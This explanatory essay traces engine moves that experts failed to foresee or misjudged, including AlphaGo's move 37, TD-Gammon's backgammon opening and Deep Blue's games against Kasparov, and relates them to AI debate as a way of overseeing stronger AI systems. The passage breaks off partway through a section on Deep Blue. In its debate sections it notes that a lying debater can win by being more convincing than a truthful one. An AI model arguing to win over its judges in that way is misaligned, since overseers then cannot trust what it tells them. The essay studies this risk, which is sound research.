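# Superhuman game strategies that experts could not foresee or judge, and what they suggest about AI debate

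## How game programs choose moves, and what an AI debate is

In 1997 a computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match for the first time, and in March 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles at the board game Go. Such programs, which players call engines, have since played many moves that the strongest humans did not expect, took for mistakes, or could explain only much later. The best known is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee. These moves interest AI safety researchers because of a proposal called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and training rewards the one that wins. If training to win can produce Go moves that no expert foresaw, it might also produce arguments that no human judge knows how to weigh. Whether the comparison holds depends on how engines choose their moves and on what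 takes the place of the board in a debate.

### Chess, Go and the Elo scale

A chess player wins by checkmate. *The Nature and Objectives of the Game of Chess*, part of the rules of the international chess federation, FIDE, defines this as attacking the opponent's king and leaving the opponent no legal move. If neither side can possibly checkmate the other, the game is a draw.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone or connected group of stones is captured and removed from the board when it has no empty point beside it. The game ends when both players pass. Each player's score is the territory they have surrounded, adjusted for captured stones, and White gets some extra points for moving second. The higher score wins. Beginners often cannot tell who is ahead halfway through a professional game, but anyone who has learned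 to count territory can work out who won a finished one.

Researchers express the strength of engines in Elo ratings, a system that the chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

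Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. FIDE's official table (2023) gives the higher-rated player 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.92 for a lead of 400, though its curve differs slightly from the formula. Ratings are comparable only among players who have played each other or the same opponents, so a Go engine's 5,000 in a laboratory's own tournament can't be compared with a chess grandmaster's 2,800.

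### Where an engine's moves come from

A game engine has to choose a move without examining every line, or sequence of moves and replies, that could follow. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^123 possible lines in chess and 10^360 in Go. An engine therefore searches, which means it looks ahead through a small selection of lines and scores the position it reaches at the end of each. Engines differ mostly in how they select lines and score positions.

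Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored chess positions with a function built largely by people. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the function added up the values of roughly 8,000 patterns, most of which the team had created or tuned by hand. One table scored a rook by whether enemy pawns stood in its column, whether it could safely reach the far end, and how close the column was to the centre. Four grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions. Beyond those, the team drew on 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that grandmasters had played. The bonus was larger if the players were strong, the games were recent, or a commentator had marked the move as good. Deep Blue searched 126 million positions a second on average during the match, so it could surprise a grandmaster by looking further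 ahead, but it scored the positions it found by human standards.

Many researchers thought this approach could not work for Go, where good positions are much harder to describe in rules. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead built AlphaGo around two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting a great many numbers using examples. The policy network gives every legal move in a position a probability, so the search can spend little time on improbable moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop early and use that estimate instead of playing every line to the end.

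A move's prior is the probability a network gives it before any search. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, which it eventually did 57% of the time. AlphaGo's prior was therefore a forecast of what a good human would play. DeepMind also improved a version of the network by having it play against earlier copies, and this version beat the human-imitating one in more than 80% of games. But the human-imitating network worked better inside the search, presumably, as Silver and colleagues suggest, because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves.

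Search can overrule the prior, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow. AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it took the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{P}{1+N}$$

where P is the prior and N the number of earlier visits. Suppose one move has a prior of 50%, another a prior of 1%, and their average results stand level. After 49 visits to the likely move the two bonuses are equal (0.5/50 against 0.01/1), and the unlikely move gets its first look. If the look turns out well, its average rises and more simulations go that way. If not, the search goes back to the likely move. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the most visited move. A move that humans would hardly ever choose can thus reach the board, though only after simulated results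 have outweighed a prior that was heavily against it.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human examples. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a training loop that starts with a network that has no knowledge of Go and plays at random. The program plays against itself, which is called self-play. At every move, the network guides a search, which usually picks a stronger move than the network would alone. The rules determine the winner at the end of the game. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the winner come closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger. The first version played 4.9 million games in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol.

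Neither of the two training signals, the search's choices and the final score, contains anything about how people play. That is why self-play can leave human habits behind. A poor habit can last for centuries in a community of players if nobody there knows how to punish it. In self-play, a copy that stumbles on the punishment wins its game, and the next version of the network shifts accordingly. (Copies of one program can share a blind spot too, so self-play removes human habits more reliably than it removes errors.)

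In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the self-taught AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained on human expert moves. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The researchers concluded that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". It still rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and only later came to favour variants that nobody had known.

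Chess showed the same mixture of familiar and unfamiliar play. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. During training, it frequently played each of the twelve most popular human chess openings. A year later, in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported 1,000 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, an engine that still relied on hand-written scoring. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It also gave up pieces early for advantages that came only much later, whereas human players and hand-built engines had put more weight on keeping them.

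Even a program with a network trained like this gets much of its strength from search. In DeepMind's tournament, the final AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 when it played its highest-prior move without search, and 5,185 with search. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the network alone practically no chance. The formula did well when checked against a match between AlphaGo Zero and the next-strongest program, AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher, which predicts a score of 0.87, and it won 89 to 11. Search also makes it hard to know why an engine made a move, because the reason is spread over many simulated lines and the engine gives no explanation.

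### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed turning argument into a game of this kind to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning. Training can use self-play, as in Go. After training, the debates are no longer needed, since a user can take the opening answer.

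Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans to Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure after each statement and been wrong, so the debate should stop only when one side believes it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate thus follows a single line through the huge tree of possible arguments, as a game between strong players does through the tree of Go. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they leave to be tested by experiment.

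Later researchers have kept this setup but varied its parts. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares the two. In the original proposal, the debaters choose what to defend. In most experiments, including the first ones by Irving and colleagues, the researchers assign one side the right answer and the other a wrong one. "Debate" is also used more loosely for several models discussing a problem and then taking a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge. Only debate before a judge is relevant here, because the other kind has nobody outside the discussion to persuade.

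### Failing to expect, to judge and to understand

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human supervisor can manage. People can do some tasks themselves. They cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can assess the result when they see it. On the hardest tasks, they cannot tell a good result from a bad one even after seeing it. Moves in a game can be sorted in much the same way. It helps to distinguish failing to foresee a move from failing to judge it, because people who tell stories about brilliant engine moves tend to confuse the two.

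An unanticipated move is one that experts would not have considered. Failing to anticipate a move is fairly harmless if experts can easily recognize that it is good once they see it, just as a crossword solver stuck on a clue can see at once that a friend's answer fits.

A move is unjudgeable if experts cannot tell how good it is even when they see it. Most car owners are in this position when one garage blames a rattle on a wheel bearing and another blames the gearbox. They cannot tell from the diagnoses which is right, and find out by paying for a repair and checking whether the rattle stops.

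People fail to understand a move when nobody can explain why it worked, even after the result is known. Similarly, people can restart a router and get the connection back without learning what was wrong.

Any of these can occur without the others. A chess player may think of a sacrifice but be unable to tell whether it works. A grandmaster may be persuaded by an engine's score that a move is good without knowing why. Time and tools also matter, since a move that baffles a commentator on live television may be clear after an evening's analysis. A claim that experts "could not judge" a move means little unless we know how long they had and whether they were using an engine.

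Someone who cannot judge a move in Go can still tell who won the game. Irving and colleagues point out that if AlphaZero recommends a move, only someone of about the same strength can say how good it is. But if two copies of AlphaZero play on from that move to the end of the game, a novice can count the score. In Go the rules are the referee, meaning they decide who won, but in an AI debate the referee is the human judge. Much of the later argument depends on that difference.

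### Sound moves and effective moves

A move is sound if it holds up against the best possible reply, and effective if it wins against the actual opponent or in front of the actual judge. Falsely telling one parent that the other has already said yes can be effective for a child, but it is unsound because a single question to the other parent defeats it. A dated receipt is a sound case for a refund, but it can still fail if the shop assistant does not read it.

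In chess and Go, every position has a definite result under perfect play by both sides, and a sound move is one that does not worsen that result for the player who makes it. Nobody can compute perfect play in games this large, so people who call a move sound usually mean that the strongest engines have searched for a refutation and not found one. That is good evidence, but a stronger engine could still find one. An argument has no result under perfect play to compute. It is sound if no reply would expose an error in it, whoever is judging.

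*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but warns that a lying model can win by being more convincing than the truthful one. Rewarding a model for winning encourages effective arguments, but it favours sound ones only to the extent that the opponent finds the best reply and the judge recognises it as the best.

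## AlphaGo's move 37: a move experts did not expect

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played the second of their five games in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Lee had lost the first game the day before, and this time he played White. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's log of the match, each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, placed AlphaGo's stones. Towards the end of the first hour, he put a black stone in a largely open area on the right-hand side of the board. This was the 37th move of the game, and it is still the usual example of a machine surprising experts.

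### The stone on the fifth line

AlphaGo played move 37 at P10, on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to a single white stone on the fourth line and on the side facing the centre. Players call this a shoulder hit. The attacker offers a trade in which the defender pushes along underneath and takes territory at the edge, while the attacker's stones form a wall facing the middle of the board.

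How good the trade is depends on which line the white stone is on. A white stone pushing along the third line gains the two empty points between itself and the edge, and on the fourth line it gains three. Conventional teaching held that a wall was worth giving up two points a stone but not three, so players made shoulder hits against stones on the third line and very rarely against stones on the fourth. AlphaGo also left a group of its own stones in the lower half of the board to play move 37. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost 5-0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then advised its developers, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it.

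Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, the highest rank, was commenting live in English with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of a Go magazine. Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming an input error. He called it "a very surprising move". Garlock said, "I thought it was a mistake." Both lines are often attributed to Redmond, which makes the professional's verdict sound firmer than it was. Another commentator admitted not knowing whether the move was good or bad.

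Other professionals may have been harsher. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, where Go players discussed the game that day, one member had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it as the work of a 4- or 5-dan. The member asked whether that was move 37. The report is second-hand and may concern a different move. Another member thought that Takemiya, a 9-dan who liked to build in the centre, would have approved of move 37, since he had pressed opponents down from as high as the sixth line.

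Lee was already outside when AlphaGo played move 37. American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*, reviewing the 2017 documentary about the match, describes a shot of him smoking on an empty terrace as the move is played. A commentator told viewers that he had gone to wash his face and recover, and the story that the move drove him from his chair has circulated ever since. When he came back, he spent more than 12 minutes on his reply according to the documentary, and nearly 15 according to a reporter at the hotel. One or two minutes would have been normal. Lee used at least a tenth of his two hours on this one move.

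The game went on for about three more hours, and both players ran into overtime before Lee resigned. The commentators had trouble with other moves too. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was high from the midpoint, when professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. A viewer's comment under *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), a video in which Redmond reviews the game, recalls that the Japanese professional Takao Shinji thought a sequence at the bottom had clearly gone White's way and struggled to see what AlphaGo was trying to do there.

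Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game. Other professionals explained his defeat with little reference to move 37. In Google's log, the Korean 9-dan Yoo Changhyuk says that Lee played safe, reached the endgame and then lost through mistakes in overtime. Another 9-dan, commenting on an American broadcast, reportedly found no errors by Lee, except perhaps that he passed up a fight at the top.

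### One in ten thousand

After the match, Google announced that, according to its data, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". This number was AlphaGo's prior for the move, its forecast of how likely a good human player was to choose it. A member of the AlphaGo team explains in the documentary that he went back to see what the program had computed.

The 1 in 10,000 figure does not measure AlphaGo's chance of winning, though some pages treat it as if it did. DevPulse, a blog, calls it AlphaGo's "own estimated win probability" for the move. If that were true, AlphaGo would have played something else. *Game 5*, Fan's published commentary on the last game of the match, gives AlphaGo's actual estimates of its winning chances in that game as 56% after move 26, 76% at move 80 and 92% at move 144.

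The forecast also describes strong players on an online Go server, and nobody has measured how often a 9-dan with two hours of thinking time would find the move. The figure therefore doesn't show that no human would play it. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 probability to move 78 in game 4, which Lee played.

The 1 in 10,000 prior is also less extreme than it sounds, because most points on a Go board have similarly low probabilities. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing at random would have been about thirty times as likely to play P10 as a human was forecast to be. But if, for illustration, ten candidate moves took 97% of the probability, the other 315 points would share 3%, or roughly 1 in 10,500 each. The prior thus puts move 37 among the hundreds of points that a strong player would overlook. That makes the move unanticipated, but the prior doesn't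 measure whether it was good, which AlphaGo relied on search to judge.

### How search reaches an improbable move

The bonus that lets an unlikely move into AlphaGo's search is proportional to the move's prior P and shrinks with the number N of visits to it. Two more factors set its size, and the full rule is

$$\text{score} = Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Q is the move's average result so far, and N_total is the number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly tried. The square root is the same for every move in a position, so it doesn't affect which move has the larger bonus. But it makes a neglected move's bonus grow relative to Q as the search visits other moves.

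With c = 1, a move with a prior of 0.0001 that the search has never tried has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 after 10,000 visits to other moves, and 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 after 1,000,000. AlphaGo counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so these bonuses are equivalent to half a percentage point and five percentage points of winning chance. The table compares them with the bonus of a favourite with a prior of 0.5 that has received all the visits so far.

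| Visits so far | Bonus of the untried move (prior 0.0001) | Bonus of the favourite (prior 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.100 | 0.0005 |

If the two moves have equal values, the search first tries the untried one after about 5,000 visits. If the favourite's value is 0.05 higher, which is 2.5 percentage points of winning chance, this takes about 260,000 visits. Setting c to 5 reduces the 260,000 to about 19,000.

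The exploration bonus does little more than get the move its first visit. The bonus halves after that visit. Once the move has had 100 of the position's million visits, the bonus is about 0.001, and the search will keep returning to the move only if its results stay good.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasoned that the move must have had "a very high action value" to overcome such a low prior. But under the search's selection rule, the move only needs a slightly higher value than its rivals, given enough visits. Bailey also wondered whether the search might never have sampled the move. This could have happened, because although the bonus for an untried move eventually passes any fixed threshold, the game clock may run out first.

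Bailey's account of where the good results came from is more persuasive. AlphaGo judged a position partly with its value network and partly by having a fast, simple program play the game out to the end. That program imitated human players, so it was unlikely to be the reason AlphaGo rated a move humans avoid so highly. The value network had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself. On this account, self-play made the move look good even though human games made it look improbable. Bailey concluded that a second AlphaGo, trained with different random choices, might never have learned that the move was good.

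### What the experts failed at

Everyone agrees that the experts did not expect the move, but it is less clear whether they could judge it. The best evidence that they could comes from Fan. He told a reporter on the day of the game that the move seemed odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the 18 black stones already on the board. In the documentary, he describes his first reaction more bluntly, saying that humans never play there because it's bad. Later he says that the stone links all the others into a network.

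AlphaGo's move 40 in game 5, a jump towards the centre, is a clearer case. Fan writes that it went beyond anything he and his colleagues had imagined, "but having seen it, we all agreed it was the right one". Nobody laughed at it or suspected an input error. Move 37 divided the people who saw it, and the others took far longer than Fan to accept it, if they accepted it at all before the result was known.

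Fan was an unusual witness because he had spent five months playing AlphaGo and advising the people who built it. That may have taught him to recognise its style, but it may also have made him readier to assume that a strange move was good. The ten-second figure is his own recollection. The commentators had no such practice with AlphaGo and had to discuss the move on air right after it was played. So most professionals had not expected the move and, for the first few minutes at least, could not judge it.

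Lee's own play suggests otherwise. After thinking for a long time, he chose a reply that later analysis with much stronger engines rates as fine. He had not expected the move and could not have said exactly how good it was, but he could work out how to respond, which is a large part of why players judge moves.

Sceptics argue that the experts never judged the move. They went from "input error" to "bad" to "brilliant" while the only new evidence was that AlphaGo was winning, and they explained why the stone worked only after the fact. Had AlphaGo lost, the sceptics say, the same people would have called it the losing move. They have a point, because AlphaGo's reputation after game 1 and its win in game 2 would have made almost any strange move look good. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, says in Google Arts & Culture's account that an original move is truly creative only if it is also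 effective, and calls move 37 critical to the win. That is a reasonable standard for creativity, but a single win can't show that a particular move was effective, since a player can win after playing a poor or harmless move.

Some of the admiration came before the result, though. During the game, one commentator called move 37 original, the kind of move that people play Go for. But people can find a move exciting without knowing whether it is good, and nobody in Seoul had a way to check.

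### Checking the move with stronger engines

KataGo, a later open-source engine that learned Go by self-play, is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), on AI Sensei, a website where players analyse their games, reports that KataGo would first play one other exchange, a move and its reply, and "then play exactly the same move". This agreement counts against the strong form of the sceptical view, because KataGo was developed outside DeepMind and trained separately. It also addresses Bailey's worry, because a move that a second program finds on its own is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

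KataGo's main developer, an expert amateur at Go, adds details that make move 37 seem somewhat less extraordinary. A recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of around 25% before any search, about 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. AlphaGo's prior reflected human habits and KataGo's comes from self-play, so a move that looked inspired in 2016 is now one of a network's first candidates. The developer also doubts that finding the move depends much on brute calculation, since the sequences that follow are not especially complicated. The hard part is to sense whether the resulting positions will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves.

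The developer also reports that KataGo's evaluation hardly changes across move 37 and the few moves after it, and that both players had other options that were about equally good. As far as anyone can tell, move 37 was sound, but AlphaGo would very likely have been just as well placed after an unremarkable move.

KataGo's evaluation is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's account of the move. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis (2026) says that the move "proved to be decisive" and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The stone may well have been in the right place, but AlphaGo chose all of its later moves with it already on the board, and a stone that a player builds on for a hundred moves will usually be useful at the end. Calling the move decisive requires showing that the game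 would have gone worse for AlphaGo without it, and KataGo's evaluation suggests that it would not have.

The engines' advantage is also easy to exaggerate. In *go lives*, Lantz describes a three-game match ten years after Lee's, in which the Korean professional Shin Jinseo lost the first game to KataGo and won the other two with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. According to KataGo's developer, the best humans can still occasionally outcalculate the engines in sharp fighting, but no human beats them at quietly accumulating small advantages over a whole game. Move 37 was a quiet move of this kind, which professionals have the least chance of proving right or wrong at the board.

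Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning (training programs by reward) at Cornell, remarks in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo consists of fairly standard pieces that most students in the class already know. The essay quotes Lee, who had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculates probabilities until he saw the move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." It also quotes one of the program's engineers, who called it "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees with this description. The two remarks are compatible, because a search rule that fits on one line, applied to enough positions by a network with enough training, can produce a move that the strongest players in the world take for a slip of the hand.

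Dean also stresses that the setting is narrow, with two players, fixed rules and a single reward at the end. Lee has come to a similar view. Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026) reports that he said at an anniversary lecture in July 2026 that AI shows overwhelming ability within a limited domain, while setting the direction is up to people.

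## Engine moves that experts saw and misjudged

The professionals who watched move 37 were unsure of it for minutes or hours. In other games, experts have confidently misjudged a machine's moves, rejecting some that later analysis supported and seeing deep purpose in others that had none.

### Backgammon's opening slot

In backgammon, two players roll dice and move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces. The first to move all their checkers off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker hits it, which sends it back to the far end of the track. The winner usually gets one point, or two if the loser has not taken any checkers off. Players compare positions by equity, the average number of points a side would win from there.

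*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by self-play more than twenty years before AlphaGo Zero. For each roll, TD-Gammon scored the positions it could reach and moved to the one with the best score. Training shifted each score towards the next one in the same game, and the last score towards the result. The program never trained on expert games, though its strongest versions used some board features that Tesauro had designed by hand. In late 1991, the first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

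For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, the slot, left the checker alone and likely to be hit, but if the opponent missed it, the player could quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers higher, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in 1992. A few top players tried the split and did well with it in tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had almost vanished from serious play.

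The experts can hardly have overlooked the split, since there are only a few ways to play a 1 at the start of the game. They knew the move and underrated it. The dice help to explain how they could do so for 30 years. If a single game's result typically strays from the average by σ points, and one play is better than another by d points, a player needs roughly

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

games with each play before the difference is twice as large as its statistical error. Assuming for illustration that σ is 1.3, a difference of a tenth of a point takes about 1,350 games with each play, and a difference of a fiftieth takes about 34,000. No human keeps records on that scale for one opening roll.

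In a rollout, a program plays out each candidate position several thousand times with different dice and compares the average results. Robertie's article relied on a rollout by TD-Gammon. Another rollout overturned a judgment that three experts had made on the spot. In the final match of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gives a player four moves of four points. Sylvester used two of them to hit an enemy checker and the other two to bring checkers from the 11 point to the 7 point. The commentators Kent Goulding, Nack Ballard and Robertie approved of the play, and Tesauro finds it hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else.

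TD-Gammon would have hit the checker too, but then moved its two back checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. By traditional standards this was a mistake, because the 21 point was supposed to be the better defensive position and the 7 point the better place for a block. In the rollout, the program's play came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point.

TD-Gammon was judging its own move here, and its estimates of equity were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, an error as large as the advantage it reported. The rollout is more reliable than those errors suggest, because it counts the results of finished games. But if the program mishandled the positions that followed Sylvester's play, the rollout would have made his play look worse than it was. Tesauro warns that in games without dice, a self-taught program can settle on a terrible strategy that looks fine as long as it only plays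 itself. Dice reduce this danger by forcing the program into varied positions. The case for the split is stronger than the case against Sylvester's play, because human players confirmed the split in tournaments.

Kit Woolsey, one of the world's ten best backgammon players, studied dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that its positional judgement was "far better than mine". He contrasted it with chess computers, which he considered very strong when they could calculate everything but weak in vague positions that required judgement. Garry Kasparov held much the same view of chess computers two years later.

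### A losing rook move

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4-2 in 1996, and they played a six-game rematch in New York in May 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected him to score at least four points. He won the first game. During that game, Deep Blue suddenly broke the position open and the commentators began to worry about him, but he had worked out the complications and was in control.

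Near the end of the game, Deep Blue was losing but could still hold out for some time. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the program had been calculating the move that would prolong the game most, but at the last second switched to a completely different one. That move, its 44th, put a rook on the square d1, and Kasparov won soon afterwards.

Campbell had already told the story to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise*, a 2012 book on prediction. Silver argued that the move shook Kasparov's confidence, and wrote that Kasparov concluded "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted in Boyd 2015). The move came from a bug, but it is easy to see why someone might draw that conclusion. A very strong program that passes up the longer defence may have looked far enough ahead to see that the longer defence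 loses too.

The bug is well attested, since Campbell helped build the machine, but accounts differ in detail. Finley reported in Wired in 2012 that Deep Blue was unable to select a move and picked one at random, which differs slightly from switching at the last second. The claim that the bug decided the match is more doubtful. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* calls it speculation and adds that IBM had fixed the bug by the second game.

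The accounts from 1997 don't support it either. Schaeffer and Plaat describe an exuberant Kasparov taking questions from the audience after game 1, and judge that Deep Blue's play had exactly matched his expectations. They fault the program for a couple of time-wasting moves and one poor positional move, but don't mention a baffling rook move. A week after the match, Kasparov wrote that game 2 was the one that "left a scar in my memory".

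Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the two games. Finley illustrates the bug with a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan that "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead" flustered Kasparov. Deep Blue was behind when it played the rook move, so Seirawan can't have been describing it. His description fits a bishop move in game 2, which the bug did not cause. Kasparov may well have overrated the rook move for an evening, but the evidence that this made him lose the match is weak.

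### The bishop move of game 2

Kasparov played Black in game 2 and chose a passive, closed opening, because programs had a reputation for playing such positions badly. Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces. By move 36 it could send its queen to b6, deep in Black's position, and win material. The Independent's notes give White a big advantage after the queen move, whether played at once or after an exchange of pawns. Deep Blue exchanged the pawns but then, on move 37, put a bishop on e4 instead, directly in front of a black pawn in the centre.

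Kasparov could not believe that a computer had chosen the bishop move. Only a few years earlier, as Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) recalls, he had declared that no computer would ever beat him. After game 3 he told the audience that he "knew" how computers played chess, that only the top players in the world could have found the move, and that people might have been making moves for Deep Blue. A week after the match, he gave a different explanation of the game with the bishop move, writing that the machine had refused a decisive short-term advantage and shown "a very human sense of danger". The two explanations contradict each other, but both rest on the belief that calculation alone could not produce such a move.

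Schaeffer and Plaat, who are computer scientists, explain how Deep Blue could have found the bishop move. It normally took about three minutes on a move but took about 15 on this one. Its first choice was the queen move, which won material. As it searched deeper, the queen move's score fell, because Kasparov's pieces would become active enough to make up for much of what he had lost. On this account, the apparent sense of danger was this drop in the score. Deep Blue then turned to the bishop move, which kept the material gain without giving Kasparov this activity. All the consequences lay within the depth that it could search.

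So Kasparov judged the move itself correctly but was wrong about what kind of player could have produced it. The commentator Maurice Ashley shared his admiration for the game, calling it an "absolute positional masterpiece" in the film that ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* reviews. The review gives the nickname "hand of god" to move 36, the pawn exchange, whereas Kasparov complained about the bishop move that followed. Deep Blue declined the queen invasion on both moves.

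IBM did little to dispel the suspicion that a grandmaster had helped Deep Blue. The Conversation reports that the company refused a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue, and released the program's detailed logs only afterwards. Later analysis of the logs found several big mistakes by Deep Blue, which would be surprising if a grandmaster had been choosing its moves, but they don't rule out help on a single move.

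### A resignation in a drawn position

Kasparov resigned game 2 after Deep Blue's 45th move, a rook move that attacked his queen. Exchanging queens would have lost, but some hours later people analysing the game with computers found that he could have drawn.

The drawing line begins with 45...Qe3, which moves the black queen into White's half of the board and lets White capture a bishop on d6. Black then plays the rook to e8, and the queen threatens to win White's bishop on e4. If White saves the bishop, Black can give perpetual check, an unending series of checks that the king cannot escape. After 47.Bf3, for example, the queen checks from c1, d2, c1 again and f4, and White makes no progress.

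The first version of this analysis left out the pawn move 47.h4, which one computer found, according to another article on the match in The Independent. If Black then takes the bishop, White wins by checking with the rook on a7 and bringing the queen to d7. More analysis produced the reply 47...h5, another pawn move, which works because the black queen can give a saving check on g4 at the end of a long line.

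One participant recalled years later on the TalkChess forum that several people spent all night using every computer they had to convince everyone else of the draw. The draw is still unproven, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn". The evidence for the draw is that people and programs searched hard for a refutation, found an apparent one, and then found an answer to it.

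Kasparov's assistants waited until lunch the next day to tell him that the game he had resigned was a draw. He thought for five minutes before conceding that he had missed it. He said he had never resigned a drawn game before.

Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov resigned because Deep Blue had outplayed him all game and he wanted to end the humiliation. He may also have trusted the machine, assuming that a program able to find the bishop move would not allow a perpetual check. That would fit his complaint after game 3 that he could not understand how the player who found the bishop move had missed an "easy" draw. But Schaeffer and Plaat point out that he had missed the draw himself, so it can't have been so easy. Other strong players, who were not facing Deep Blue, also thought the position was lost, and it took a roomful of computers to confirm the draw. We don't need the machine's reputation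 to explain why a tired player in a miserable position missed it.

Deep Blue's search reached the consequences of the bishop move but stopped a few moves short of the perpetual check, so it was wrong in any case to infer from the move that Deep Blue had seen the draw. A human who sees far in one position will usually see about as far in a similar one, but Deep Blue's strength ended more abruptly, at a depth its opponent could not observe.

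### Moves that a grandmaster rejected

Commentators joked about Deep Blue's stranger moves throughout the match. John Nunn, a grandmaster once ranked in the world's top ten, recorded objections that stronger engines could later check. Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, compared Nunn's notes on games 3 and 4 with Deep Blue's logs and the moves chosen by Komodo 8, one of the best engines of 2014.

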